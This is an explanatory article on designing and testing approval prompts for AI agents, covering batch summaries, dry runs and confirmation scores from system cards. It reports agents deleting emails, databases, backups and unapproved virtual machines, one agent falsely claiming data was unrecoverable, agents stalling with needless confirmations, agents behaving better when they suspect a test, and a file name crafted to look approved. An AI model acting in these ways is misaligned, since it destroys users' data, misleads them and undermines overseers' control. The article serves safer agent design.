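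GoCardless, a payment company, collects the payer's confirmation itself instead of leaving this to the agent. Its *What we learned building the UK’s first agentic bank payment* (2026) describes a donation that a person set up by chatting with an agent. The company couldn't guarantee that an AI model would always show the right disclosures or record consent correctly, so it displays its own form inside the chat. The payer enters and confirms their details there and, for one-off payments, approves the payment in their banking app. GoCardless tells the agent only whether the payer has confirmed.

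Exact details help only if people check them. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) describes an experiment in which a bank texted customers the payment details and a code. 21% of users failed to notice when an attack had changed half the digits of the account number. The attack succeeded 61% of the time when it had changed only one digit out of eight.

Alzomai and colleagues concluded that software should make this comparison. They proposed that the user's phone photograph the payment on the computer screen and compare it with the bank's message. More simply, if the user typed an account number, an agent's software could compare it with the one in the tool call and highlight any difference. If the user only named the payee, the software could show the name registered for the account. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a name check for euro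 transfers since October 2025.

For some actions, the tool call doesn't show the effect. A call that runs a script, for example, may contain only the script's name. The software can then try a dry run, which computes what the operation would change before making any changes. It can also run the operation on a protected copy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, a system that does this for files. The agent works as usual, but its changes reach the real files only after the user has reviewed a list of what it modified, deleted or renamed.

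The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage in the record of changes and reversed it. In the other three, the changes looked right to the agent, but the user could still reject them before they took effect. But an agent can't undo reading a password, so YoloFS prompts the user before an agent opens sensitive files. A protected copy of the user's files also can't show how a client will react to an email.

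### When the summary is wrong

A clear summary that is wrong or incomplete can make a bad action look safe. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust a confident but incorrect statement and stop checking for themselves. They cite an earlier study in which a new display helped people find errors in agents' work faster but also increased their false confidence. One of Qin and Duan's participants had a similar worry, saying of the explanations, "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation".

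In the study with 80 people, every summary was correct. Hossain and colleagues separately tested whether their software could find the relevant consequences by itself. The software tracks where the contents of each file came from and compares the effect of the next action with the user's restrictions. Of 120 prohibited actions, it detected 107, missed seven and lacked the evidence to judge six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions.

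The consequence prompt could lose its advantage if the software misses a few violations. Suppose users approve 24.2% of the 107 violations that the software detects, as they did in the study, but trust the prompt and approve all 13 that the software misses. They would then approve about 39 of the 120, or 32%, the same share as with the full log. This assumption is pessimistic, particularly for the six cases in which the software found that evidence was missing and could have told the user.

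The software also depends on a full record of the agent's actions. When it received only part of that record, it detected 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%. An agent that works across an email account, a web browser and a company database may often leave such gaps, because no single program records everything it does.

For this reason, Hossain and colleagues want every statement in the prompt to link to the recorded steps behind it, and any missing information to be marked as missing. The prompt should clearly distinguish "No other people affected" from "We couldn't check who else is affected." In its instructions for the AI reviewer, *Shall We Approve?* similarly warns that the absence of an observed effect doesn't prove a command is safe. For instance, if a script downloads more code when it runs, the prompt should tell the user that the script's effects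 are unknown, even if a trial run looked harmless.

The software should also put text from outside sources, such as file names and descriptions the agent has copied from web pages, in quotation marks and apart from its own statements. An attacker can name a file "approved by finance.csv", and a prompt that repeats the name as plain text will make the file look approved.

Links to the evidence help only if people open them when something is wrong. Hossain and colleagues propose a study that gives reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and measures how many they catch. A product team could run a small version before release by telling testers that a folder is private when the linked settings show it is public, then counting how many notice.

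## Presenting many actions in one prompt

A prompt can describe the whole effect of one action, but users are unlikely to read that much detail for each of 400 actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a mailbox of 6,200 messages, and the agent selects 400, eight of them by mistake. Five of the eight are receipts the user needs for a tax return. The other three are a ticket for a concert next month, a notice from the landlord, and a newsletter that the agent plans to cancel but the user still reads.

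If the agent only asks "May I clean up your mailbox?", the user can't tell which messages it selected. A list of all 400 messages takes 20 minutes to read at three seconds per line, and 392 of the lines need no correction. Most people would probably skim the first screen and approve the rest.

Programmers have the same difficulty with code written by agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 69% agreed that reading line by line couldn't keep up with what agents produce.

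Agents also select the wrong items fairly often. In 50 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent understood the task but applied it too widely. For example, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all of the project's code.

### A summary the user can check

A better prompt summarises the exact list of messages and shows individual ones only where the user's judgement matters. The software can build it in seven steps:

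1. Do a dry run of the whole clean-up.
2. State the rule behind the selection, the number of messages, and how many the mailbox contains. For payments, also state the total amount.
3. Group the messages by what will happen to them, not by sender or date.
4. Separate the actions that nobody can undo, and list all of them.
5. List the exceptions, meaning messages that fit the rule but differ from the others in some way that could matter.
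6. Show a few examples of the rest.
7. Let the user approve some of the actions and leave out others.

For the mailbox, the result could look like this:

> **Clean up 400 of your 6,200 messages?**
>
> **You asked:** "Clean up my mailbox."
>
> **Selection:** Messages from mailing services that are more than six months old and have no star.
>
> **Archive 340 newsletters and notifications.** You can move them back at any time.
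>
> **Move 48 expired offers to the trash.** You can restore them for 30 days.
>
> **Unsubscribe from 12 newsletters and archive the messages.** The agent will send each sender a request, which you can't take back. *(All 12 names appear here.)*
>
> **Check these 20 messages from the first two groups:** 11 have attachments, 6 come from senders you have written to, and 3 mention a future date. *(All 20 appear here.)*
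>
> **Examples of the other 368:** "30% off garden chairs", "Your weekly traffic report"
>
> [Change nothing] [Choose what to leave out] [Clean up all 400]

The user now has 32 messages to look at instead of 400. The receipts have attachments, the ticket mentions a future date, and the user has written to the landlord before, so seven of the eight mistakes are among the exceptions. The eighth, the newsletter, is in the list of 12. Real mistakes won't always be this easy to spot, but the software can find these using only simple facts about each message.

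Each part of the summary can expose a different mistake. A user who expected about 50 messages would see from the count that something was wrong. The rule shows that the agent treats everything from a mailing service as unimportant, which causes the problem with the receipts. But a reasonable-sounding rule can still select the wrong messages, so the user needs to see its results too.

Cloudscape already recommends a form of partial approval. When an agent asks to use several tools, the user goes through them one at a time and can skip any. This works for three tools but not for 400 messages, where the user should be able to leave out a whole group with one click.

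Excluding one action from a batch can affect the others. If the agent plans to delete a folder once it is empty, and the user keeps five messages in it, the folder has to stay. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that people were uncomfortable changing one of an agent's steps because they couldn't predict how the change would affect later ones. The system it describes regenerates the later steps and keeps the original version for comparison. A mailbox agent can simply repeat the dry run and update the summary before the user gives final approval.

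### How established tools preview bulk changes

People who manage servers, databases and files have used previews like this for years. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers and networks, produces a plan before it changes anything. As HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains, Terraform reads the current state of the resources, compares it with the configuration, and proposes the changes that would make them match. The plan lists what Terraform would add, change and destroy. Users can save the plan, and according to HashiCorp, applying a saved plan makes only the changes listed in it.

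In many databases, an administrator can test a change, such as a deletion, inside a transaction. They run it, count the affected rows and inspect the result, then either make the change permanent or roll it back. The file-copying program rsync has a dry-run option that lists what it would copy or delete.

| Preview | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Terraform plan | Resources to add, change or destroy | Services outside the configuration that depend on a destroyed server |
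| Database transaction | The rows as they would look after the change | Emails or payments that another program triggers after the change becomes permanent |
| rsync dry run | Files to copy, overwrite or delete | A disk that fills up during the real copy, or programs that still need a deleted file |

None of these previews shows everything that will happen in other systems. In the mailbox example, a dry run can list the 400 messages and the action for each. It can't show how the 12 senders will handle the requests, or that an accounting program collects receipts from the inbox and will no longer find them. The prompt should mention any known gaps like these.

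A dry run is still much more informative than the text of a command. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of a command meant to delete temporary build files before rebuilding a program. The command follows instructions stored in the project, so it deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code and the project's history in another.

One research system runs each command in a protected environment and gives an AI reviewer a report of the effects. On tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, 7.8% of runs ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. The new system blocked only 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. These results are for an AI reviewer, so they don't show how much people would benefit. The environment had no network access, so it couldn't have tested the unsubscribe requests.

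### Why ten random examples are not enough

A designer might be tempted to skip the exceptions and show ten random messages. The chance that the first one is a correct selection is 392 in 400. If it is, 391 of the remaining 399 are correct, and so on. The chance that all ten are correct is

(392/400) × (391/399) × … × (383/391) ≈ 0.8152

so the sample contains at least one of the eight mistakes only about 18% of the time. In the other 82% of cases, the user sees ten harmless newsletters and has more reason to approve the batch than before.

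The chance of finding a mistake rises slowly with sample size. The user would need to see 33 random messages for a 50% chance of finding one, and about 124 for a 95% chance. The user also can't tell much from ten correct examples about how bad the selection could be. Even if 100 of the 400 messages were wrong, ten random ones would all be correct about 5% of the time.

The examples should instead be the messages most likely to be wrong. Suppose the prompt has room for only ten of the 20 exceptions, and seven of the 20 are mistakes. A random ten would include at least one mistake 99.8% of the time, and 3.5 mistakes on average.

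Software won't usually identify doubtful items this well. Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2026) provide a more realistic benchmark in *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*. They analysed 3.9 million edits that users had suggested on a question-and-answer site for programmers. Reviewers had rejected about 16% of them. The researchers' model ranked edits by the risk of rejection, and the riskiest 14.6% contained 41.7% of the rejected edits.

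With a ranking of that quality, the riskiest 58 of the 400 messages would contain about three of the eight mistakes. Ten examples drawn from those 58 would include at least one mistake about 44% of the time. This is much better than 18%, but still too low for the prompt to rely on examples alone. To catch 80.8% of the rejected edits, reviewers would have had to read 52.3% of all edits. The comparison is rough because mistakes were far more common on Stack Overflow than in the mailbox.

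Shanto and colleagues found that an editor's past record distinguished good edits from bad ones better than any feature of the edit itself. Three general-purpose AI models, given no training examples, found 24% to 31% of the bad edits, compared with 78% for the ranking model. Newer AI models might do better, but a mailbox agent should probably also use its records, such as whether the user has ever kept or answered a message from the same sender.

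The order should also reflect the cost of a mistake. If the concert ticket cost $150 and the agent had a 5% chance of being wrong to select it, the expected loss is $7.50. If a receipt has a 20% chance of being wrong and a $20 tax deduction is at stake, the expected loss is $4. The ticket should come first even though the receipt is more likely to be a mistake. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026), which studies how AI models carry one revision through the rest of a document, similarly suggests putting the most critical edits first and letting users say in advance which items are critical.

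A few random examples are still useful, because the software that looks for doubtful messages may miss the same problems as the agent. The prompt should label the random examples and the doubtful ones separately. Otherwise, a user who sees three mistakes among ten examples may conclude that 30% of the batch is wrong.

A sample of the selected messages cannot show what the agent left out. Omissions do little harm in an inbox clean-up, where a few old newsletters stay behind. But if a shop asks an agent to email everyone who bought a faulty heater, leaving out a customer is the most serious error. For such tasks, the prompt should also show items that narrowly failed to meet the rule, such as orders that list the heater under an older name.

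### What user studies show

There is little direct evidence about how people approve batches of agent actions. Hossain and colleagues tested their consequence-based prompt on one request at a time, and research on plan approval has looked at outlines of different steps. No published experiment seems to have measured how many known mistakes people catch when reviewing summaries of hundreds of agent actions.

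The closest evidence comes from text editing. *Cluster-Based Find and Replace* (Miller and Marshall, 2004) compared two ways of replacing text throughout a document. Ordinary find and replace let users replace matches one at a time or all at once. The other version grouped similar matches so that users could replace a whole group. Sixteen people did four tasks, two with each version.

Grouping helped a lot when the groups fit the task. In an exam timetable, participants had to change "M" to "Monday" without changing other uses of the letter, such as people's initials. When the software sorted the 97 matches into 11 groups, the median time fell from about eight and a half minutes to three, and the share of first attempts with errors fell from 71% to 13%.

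In another task, participants had to replace question marks with apostrophes or quotation marks, depending on the sentence. Grouping raised the median time from about four and a half minutes to ten, because people had to find each match in the document to read the words around it. The other two tasks showed no significant difference. Only seven or eight people did each task with each version, so these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that grouping works when decisions depend on a visible common feature, not when people have to read every item.

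In Miller and Marshall's earlier prototypes, nearly all users tried to get the whole selection right before they replaced anything, which is a good argument for partial approval. They found abstract descriptions of a group's features unhelpful and opened every group to see what was in it. A label such as "340 newsletters" is therefore not enough, and the user should be able to open the group and remove single messages.

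*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 people who used AI to add new information to long lists, such as an AI assistant's memories of its user. Half of them first had the software mark the entries that conflicted with the new information, then resolved the conflicts one by one, although they could have had the AI revise everything at once. Participants didn't report a significantly higher workload than with a more automated tool, but a difference would be hard to detect with so few people.

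In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other kinds of risky action without checking them closely. This may only mean that careful people check both code changes and risky actions.

Evidence from related tasks gives some support for grouping actions and for letting people approve only part of a batch. The advice to list irreversible actions separately and to show doubtful items first is an inference from the sampling calculation, the Stack Overflow data and common design practice. The advice below on expiry, changes and failures comes mostly from software engineering. Researchers have tested some of it on software, but not on people who approve an agent's work.

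### What one approval covers

When the user approves the batch, they agree only to specific actions on the messages in the summary, not to everything the rule might select later. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, recommends that software enforce this with a digital fingerprint of the approved actions. If the actions change, the fingerprint no longer matches and the software blocks them. In the slides' sample code, an approval works only once and expires after 15 minutes.

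A request can go unanswered for days. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes an expense that waits up to seven days for approval, and shows how to send a reminder after four hours and involve a manager after 24. The wait itself does no harm, but the summary becomes outdated. If the user opens the mailbox request after three days, the software should repeat the dry run before they answer.

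The mailbox can also change between approval and execution. Suppose six more messages pass the six-month age limit and fit the rule, the user opens 30 of the selected messages, and the landlord replies in one of the selected conversations. The agent should leave the six messages alone because they weren't on the list. It can still archive the 30, since opening them doesn't affect the decision. It should leave out the landlord's conversation and ask about it separately, because it is now active.

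A simple check for changes can't distinguish harmless changes from those that make an operation unsafe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested several checks on 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or revoking someone's access, by changing the data just before each operation ran. When the change was harmless, a check for any change in the system blocked every operation, and a check for any new version of the affected record blocked 80%. A check of the specific conditions that made the operation safe blocked none.

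All three checks prevented every unsafe operation in the main test, but the third protects only against hazards covered by its written conditions. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, the third check missed all five. A designer could therefore check conditions for actions that are easy to undo, such as archiving, and require a new confirmation after any change to an irreversible action.

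The software, not the AI model, should keep track of what the user approved. In the same tests, a version check never allowed an unsafe operation when the software recorded the version number. When the check relied on the number the model supplied, it allowed unsafe operations in 4.9% of cases, mostly because some models gave a different number from the one they had seen.

In an exercise UT Austin gives its students, a teacher approves 120 students' grades for a tool to publish, and one score changes before the tool publishes them. The approval can't cover the new score, because the teacher accepted a different grade for that student. The tool can publish the other 119 grades only if the teacher agreed to a partial release.

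The new request should show only the difference, such as "One of 120 grades has changed, from 84 to 48", so the teacher doesn't have to search for it.

### When something goes wrong partway

A batch can also fail halfway. Suppose the connection drops after the agent has archived 230 messages. The software needs a record of which messages it has finished, which it hasn't started, and which are uncertain. Zheng and colleagues point out that a confirmation from the other system can get lost even though the change went through. Archiving a message twice does no harm, but paying an invoice twice does, so the software should check whether an uncertain action has already happened before retrying it.

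If the approval is still valid, the agent can finish the remaining messages without asking again, but it can't switch to a different method. If archiving keeps failing, for instance, the agent would need new approval to move the messages to the trash instead.

Some batches should either finish completely or not happen at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes treating an agent's whole task like a database transaction. If the result doesn't meet the required conditions, the system reverses the steps or compensates for them. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that checks the combined effects of a task before any of them becomes irreversible. A half-cleaned mailbox is harmless, but if an agent stops halfway through moving a company's files to a new server, staff won't know which server holds the file they need. The prompt should therefore state what happens if the batch fails. Leaving irreversible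 actions until last also helps. The 12 unsubscribe requests would then go out only after the rest of the clean-up had worked.

Software can stop a failing batch automatically. Amazon's S3 Batch Operations performs one operation on many stored files. According to AWS's *Tracking job status and completion reports*, once a job has run at least 1,000 tasks, it stops if more than half of them have failed. A batch of 400 would never reach that minimum, so an agent needs a lower one. A failure limit also wouldn't detect wrong selections, because archiving a tax receipt by mistake doesn't count as a failure.

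To catch wrong selections, the agent can process a small portion first and let the user check the result. A random portion of 20 messages would include at least one of the eight mistakes only 34% of the time, so it is better to start with doubtful messages, as long as the action is easy to reverse.

If the user finds a receipt in the archive, restoring that one message leaves the other four receipts in the batch. The agent should stop, restore the first portion and look for the cause. In this case, the shop sends receipts and advertisements from the same address. After the agent corrects the rule, a new dry run selects 395 messages. The agent should then ask for a new approval, showing which five messages it removed and whether it added any.

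An agent that succeeds on a small portion of a batch may still fail on the whole. Summer Yue's agent had worked well on her test mailbox. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her explanation that her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and lost her instruction to wait for approval when it did.

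### The final report

After the batch, the user needs to know what actually happened. Suppose they left out all eight mistakes at the prompt and approved the other 392 messages. The report could look like this:

> **Cleaned up 391 of the 392 messages you approved**
>
> **Archived:** 333 of 334. You had already deleted the other one.
>
> **Moved to the trash:** 47. You can restore them for 30 days.
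>
> **Unsubscribed:** The agent sent 11 requests and archived the messages. Two senders haven't confirmed yet.
>
> **Left alone:** The 8 messages you took out.
>
> [Undo archiving] [Restore from trash] [See every message]

The software should write this report by comparing the approved list with the mailbox itself. UT Austin warns that an agent's own account is not evidence. Replit's agent deleted a live database and told its user that nobody could restore the data, but a restore worked.

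The full list should be available even if the summary is short. AWS's *Examples* of completion reports list each item's name, status and a description of any error. The service can also produce a report for a failed or cancelled job. For irreversible actions, Cloudscape recommends that the agent also report what it kept and for how long.

The report gives the user another chance to find mistakes they missed at the prompt. At the end of his experiment, Yan showed participants each action that had run and asked whether they were fine with it, hadn't wanted it or weren't sure. A mailbox agent could ask the same about the few most doubtful messages.

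The user has to see the report while they can still undo the changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that users discovered the damage only later in 10% of the cases where the researchers could tell, and that 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved permanent loss. A reminder listing the 47 messages a few days before the trash empties would give the user a last chance to restore any of them.

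## Measuring whether the agent asks when it should

Even a clear prompt doesn't help if the agent acts without showing it. To measure this, testers give the agent tasks with known risks and count two kinds of error: consequential actions it took without asking, and questions it didn't need to ask.

### Recall and its counterpart

Confirmation recall has a counterpart called precision, the share of the agent's requests that were needed:

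recall = needed requests ÷ actions that required a confirmation

precision = needed requests ÷ all requests

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 50 of which require confirmation. It asks for confirmation 60 times, and 47 of those requests are needed. Its recall is 47/50, or 94%, because it skips three required confirmations. Its precision is 47/60, or 78%, because 13 of its requests are unnecessary.

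An agent that asked before all 1,000 actions would have perfect recall, so a developer who looked only at recall would prefer it. But its precision would be 5%, and its user would have to read 20 prompts for each one that mattered. Because of approval fatigue, it could well protect its user less than one that asks less often.

Precision depends on how many of the test actions require confirmation. Suppose an agent asks before 94% of the actions that require it and 2% of those that don't. If half of 100 test actions require confirmation, the agent makes 47 needed requests and one unnecessary one, for a precision of 98%. In everyday work, where perhaps 10 in 1,000 actions require confirmation, it makes about nine needed requests and 20 unnecessary ones, and its precision falls to 32%. Testers should therefore count unnecessary requests on ordinary tasks, not dangerous ones.

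### How to build a test

Suppose testers want to know whether an agent asks properly when a user tells it to return a pair of boots to an online shop and let the seller know. They need four things:

- A scenario, here a mock shop and mailbox containing the order and the seller's address, so that the agent can't send anything real.
- Labels for the actions that require a confirmation. Submitting the return and sending the email do, but filling in the form doesn't.
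- A simulated user, which can be a script or a second AI model, to answer the agent's questions. It should refuse some requests, or the test can't show whether the agent respects a refusal.
- A grader, usually another AI model, that reads the record and checks whether the agent asked before each labelled action.

OpenAI's 607-task test for Operator covered 20 categories of risky action.

The grader should also check that the agent waited for an answer, because a grader that looks only for a question would pass an agent that asks and then goes ahead without a reply. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before certain actions (81%) but sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated messages. According to OpenAI's account of these tests, the model's reasoning in some cases identified the messages as automated.

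Graders make mistakes too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a recall of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, but warns that this is an underestimate because the agent had asked in many of the cases graded as failures. OpenAI doesn't say how many. If half of the failures were grading errors, the true recall would be 95.5%. People can estimate the error rate by checking a sample of the grader's decisions, including the passes, since a grader can also pass a run in which the agent asked too late.

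Paired scenarios are particularly useful. To test the automated reviewer for dots, its always-on agents, OpenAI edited records of real work by its employees' agents so that one action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the part of the user's message that had authorised it. It made 30 such cases for each of six types of problem. It also ran the reviewer on 5,000 unedited requests to see how many the reviewer would deny in ordinary work.

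The same method would work for an agent's own questions. If the agent asks both when the user's message contains the authorisation and when an edited version omits it, it is probably asking out of habit. If it asks in neither case, it hasn't noticed that the permission is missing from the edited version. Only an agent that proceeds in the original and asks in the edited version has understood what the user allowed.

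### How the labels change the score

An agent's score depends heavily on which actions the testers label as needing confirmation. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes Operator's instructions, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had obtained. Under those instructions, the agent had to ask before the final step of any task with external side effects, including moving files, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. OpenAI's current guidance exempts file moves that the user explicitly requested.

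Suppose a test contains 60 purchases, messages and deletions, plus 40 file moves that the user explicitly requested. The agent asks before 57 of the 60 and 10 of the 40 file moves. The table shows its scores under each set of labels.

| | Every file move requires a confirmation | Requested file moves don't |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that require a confirmation | 100 | 60 |
| Needed requests | 67 | 57 |
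| Unnecessary requests | 0 | 10 |
| Recall | 67% | 95% |
| Precision | 100% | 85% |

The agent did the same things in both columns. A developer could raise recall by shortening the list of actions that count, without changing the agent. Anyone comparing two scores should first check that they use the same labels.

The labels also have to specify the target of an action. If a user authorises an agent to delete one folder and it deletes another, the deletion would count as authorised under a label that specifies only "deleting folders".

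### OpenAI's scores in 2025

OpenAI has published confirmation scores for its agents since January 2025. The first three sets came from the original test:

| Published | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 92% | | |
| May 2025 | 92% | 94% | |
| July 2025 | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |

In an addendum about the o3 version of Operator, OpenAI (2025) described the new model's score of 94% as an improvement on the older model's 92%. Two months later, it reported 92.1% and 90.8% for the same two products, without explaining why both scores had fallen. The drops of 1.9 and 1.2 points are about as large as the differences between the models.

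Chance could account for much of the difference between the agents. If each of the 607 tasks ran once, a score of 92% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. These figures therefore show that all three agents asked about nine times out of ten, but not which was best.

The agents did much better on what OpenAI called critical actions. ChatGPT agent asked before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of changes to permissions (such as who can open a document) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. Most of the missing confirmations were evidently for less serious actions, so the overall figure is less worrying than it looks.

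OpenAI also gave ChatGPT agent eight tasks with a high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. This is weak evidence, because an agent that fails 31% of such tasks would have a 5% chance of passing all eight.

### The revised test of 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI introduced a "new improved version" of the test and ran it on GPT-5.4 and older models. The new scores aren't comparable with those from 2025, so the rise from 91.0% for ChatGPT agent to 0.94 for GPT-5.4 doesn't show that agents got better at asking. The table combines that card with OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the latter of which covers the models Sol, Terra and Luna.

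| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The general score hardly moved across these models, although they became much more capable in other ways. The remaining failures may be cases where reasonable people would disagree about the label, or the grader may be making some of the same mistakes as in 2025. The models also may not have improved at noticing less obvious risks. OpenAI published neither the number of tasks nor examples of failures for this test, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Differences of one or two hundredths may well be noise.

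Anthropic's figures for auto mode aren't a substitute, because they describe a separate classifier that blocks commands, not how often Claude itself asks.

### What a score of 0.94 means

If the general score is a recall, as in the 2025 test, an agent that scores 0.94 will skip an average of three confirmations for every 50 actions that require one. If its failures are independent, the chance that it asks before all 50 is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. The table gives the same figures for other scores.

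| Recall | Confirmations skipped out of 50, on average | Chance that the agent asks all 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.94 | 3 | 5% |
| 0.91 | 4.5 | 1% |

The top row matters because a reported 1.00 may be rounded up from 0.995. An agent with that true rate would still have a 22% chance of making at least one of 50 payments without asking.

Failures probably aren't independent, though. An agent that doesn't take into account that editing a calendar event notifies the guests will fail to ask every time. In an extreme case, an agent could ask whenever it should in 94% of tasks and never in the other 6%. Its recall would still be 0.94, but most users would see no failures, while a few would see one every time the agent should have asked. A list of the types of action the agent missed is therefore more useful than its average recall.

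Long-running work is harder than a short test. OpenAI gave dots an initial task, several related tasks and a final one, and often changed their permissions without telling them directly, so the agents had to work out the new limits from business records and earlier decisions. Moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. No run caused severe harm. In a separate test with explicit permission changes, the agents adapted in all 17 cases, so the difficulty seems to lie in noticing unannounced changes.

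Agents may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In a simulation based on real coding tasks from inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that is careful to ask before acting in an obviously artificial mailbox may be less careful in a real one.

### Unnecessary confirmations as a form of deception

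Researchers can reduce that problem by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to look for misbehaviour. After the model's release, they applied the same grader to its real replies.

"Confirmation hacking", one of the behaviours they tracked, occurred in 45.0 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2 and 17.6 by GPT-5.4, a fall of about 60%. The simulation had predicted a fall to 22.6, which was most of the actual improvement.

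In its card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among deceptive behaviours, alongside others such as lying about tools. The definition in the GPT-5.6 card covers only an agent that asks for permission as a way of avoiding the task, when it already has everything it needs and neither a policy nor an ambiguity requires it to stop.

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for the total sales by month. The agent replies that it can calculate the totals and asks whether it should go ahead. The user already answered that question by making the request. The reply makes the agent look careful when it has done none of the work. If people or automated graders reward such replies during training, a model could learn to ask instead of attempting difficult tasks.

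An agent that asks for unnecessary confirmation, such as before renaming a harmless file, may have misjudged the risk rather than be avoiding work. The user loses the same few seconds either way, but the remedy differs. A clearer policy could help an agent that misjudges risk, while an agent that avoids work needs training that doesn't reward stalling.

The figures from Williams and colleagues also can't show how often agents ask unnecessarily. The data excluded Codex and business accounts, and most chat replies don't involve any action, so a rate of 17.6 per 100,000 replies could be a large or a small share of the confirmations the model requested. Unnecessary requests per task would be a more useful measure for an agent.

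OpenAI has reported both errors for refusals. In its 2025 addendum, it said the o3 version of Operator wrongly refused 13% of acceptable requests in a test, down from 30% for the older version. For confirmations, the addendum gives only the share of cases in which the agent asked. If a developer published both figures for confirmations, readers could much more easily tell whether higher recall came from better judgment or just from more questions.

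### Asking is not the same as avoiding damage

Testers need to measure what happened to the user's data separately from whether the agent asked for confirmation. An agent can pass a confirmation test by asking "Shall I tidy up this folder?" and still delete the user's unsaved edits after getting a yes. It can also fail the test by sending a correct email without asking, which harms nobody.

OpenAI has an evaluation for coding agents that adds a simulated user's changes to the agent's workspace and measures whether the agent completes its task without destroying them. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.76, GPT-5.3-Codex 0.88, GPT-5.4 0.86 and GPT-5.5 0.90. Models that ask for confirmation more often don't necessarily destroy less. GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest general confirmation score in the table above, but it preserved data slightly better than GPT-5.4.

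An agent can also avoid damage by achieving very little. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a stricter score that counts a run only if the agent preserved the data and also did the task correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol preserved the data in 83% of runs but met both conditions in only 44%, so in 39% of runs the data was safe but the task was not done correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 88% and 44% in this version of the test. These scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones, because earlier models were tested with extra instructions to be cautious, which OpenAI dropped for GPT-5.6.

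OpenAI's workplace tests of its written confirmation policy come closer to connecting the two measures. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. It made no real difference to Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. An agent can identify a payment as something to ask about, but it may not detect confidential information in an ordinary-looking message.

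These tests were deliberately difficult, and serious errors are much rarer in ordinary work. In the simulation based on internal coding tasks, an AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of 54,218 tasks with Astra and 73 with Sol. This category includes deleting data from cloud storage without approval, as well as other behaviour such as disabling monitoring.

### Written instructions and enforced gates

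All of these scores describe how a model behaves when nothing forces it to ask. A developer can also build a gate, a rule in the harness that blocks certain tool calls until the user approves them. A gate works even if the model forgets a written instruction to ask or doesn't recognise that the instruction applies.

A short confirmation test can miss failures that appear only in long sessions. Summer Yue's agent would have scored well if tested on her small mailbox, but it deleted her emails after it compressed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction to ask first. A test would have caught this only if it ran long enough for the agent to lose the instruction. A gate on deletions would not have depended on the conversation record.

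The startup PocketOS had a similar experience with a coding agent in Cursor, according to index.vn. The agent's rules prohibited irreversible actions unless the user had requested them, but it used a key created for managing a website's domain to delete the company's data. The hosting service, Railway, carried out the command immediately, without asking for confirmation. It also deleted the backups, because it stored them in the same place as the data, leaving PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, so remembering an instruction evidently isn't enough either.

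OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes a different failure, which happened inside the company. A user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed folders of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

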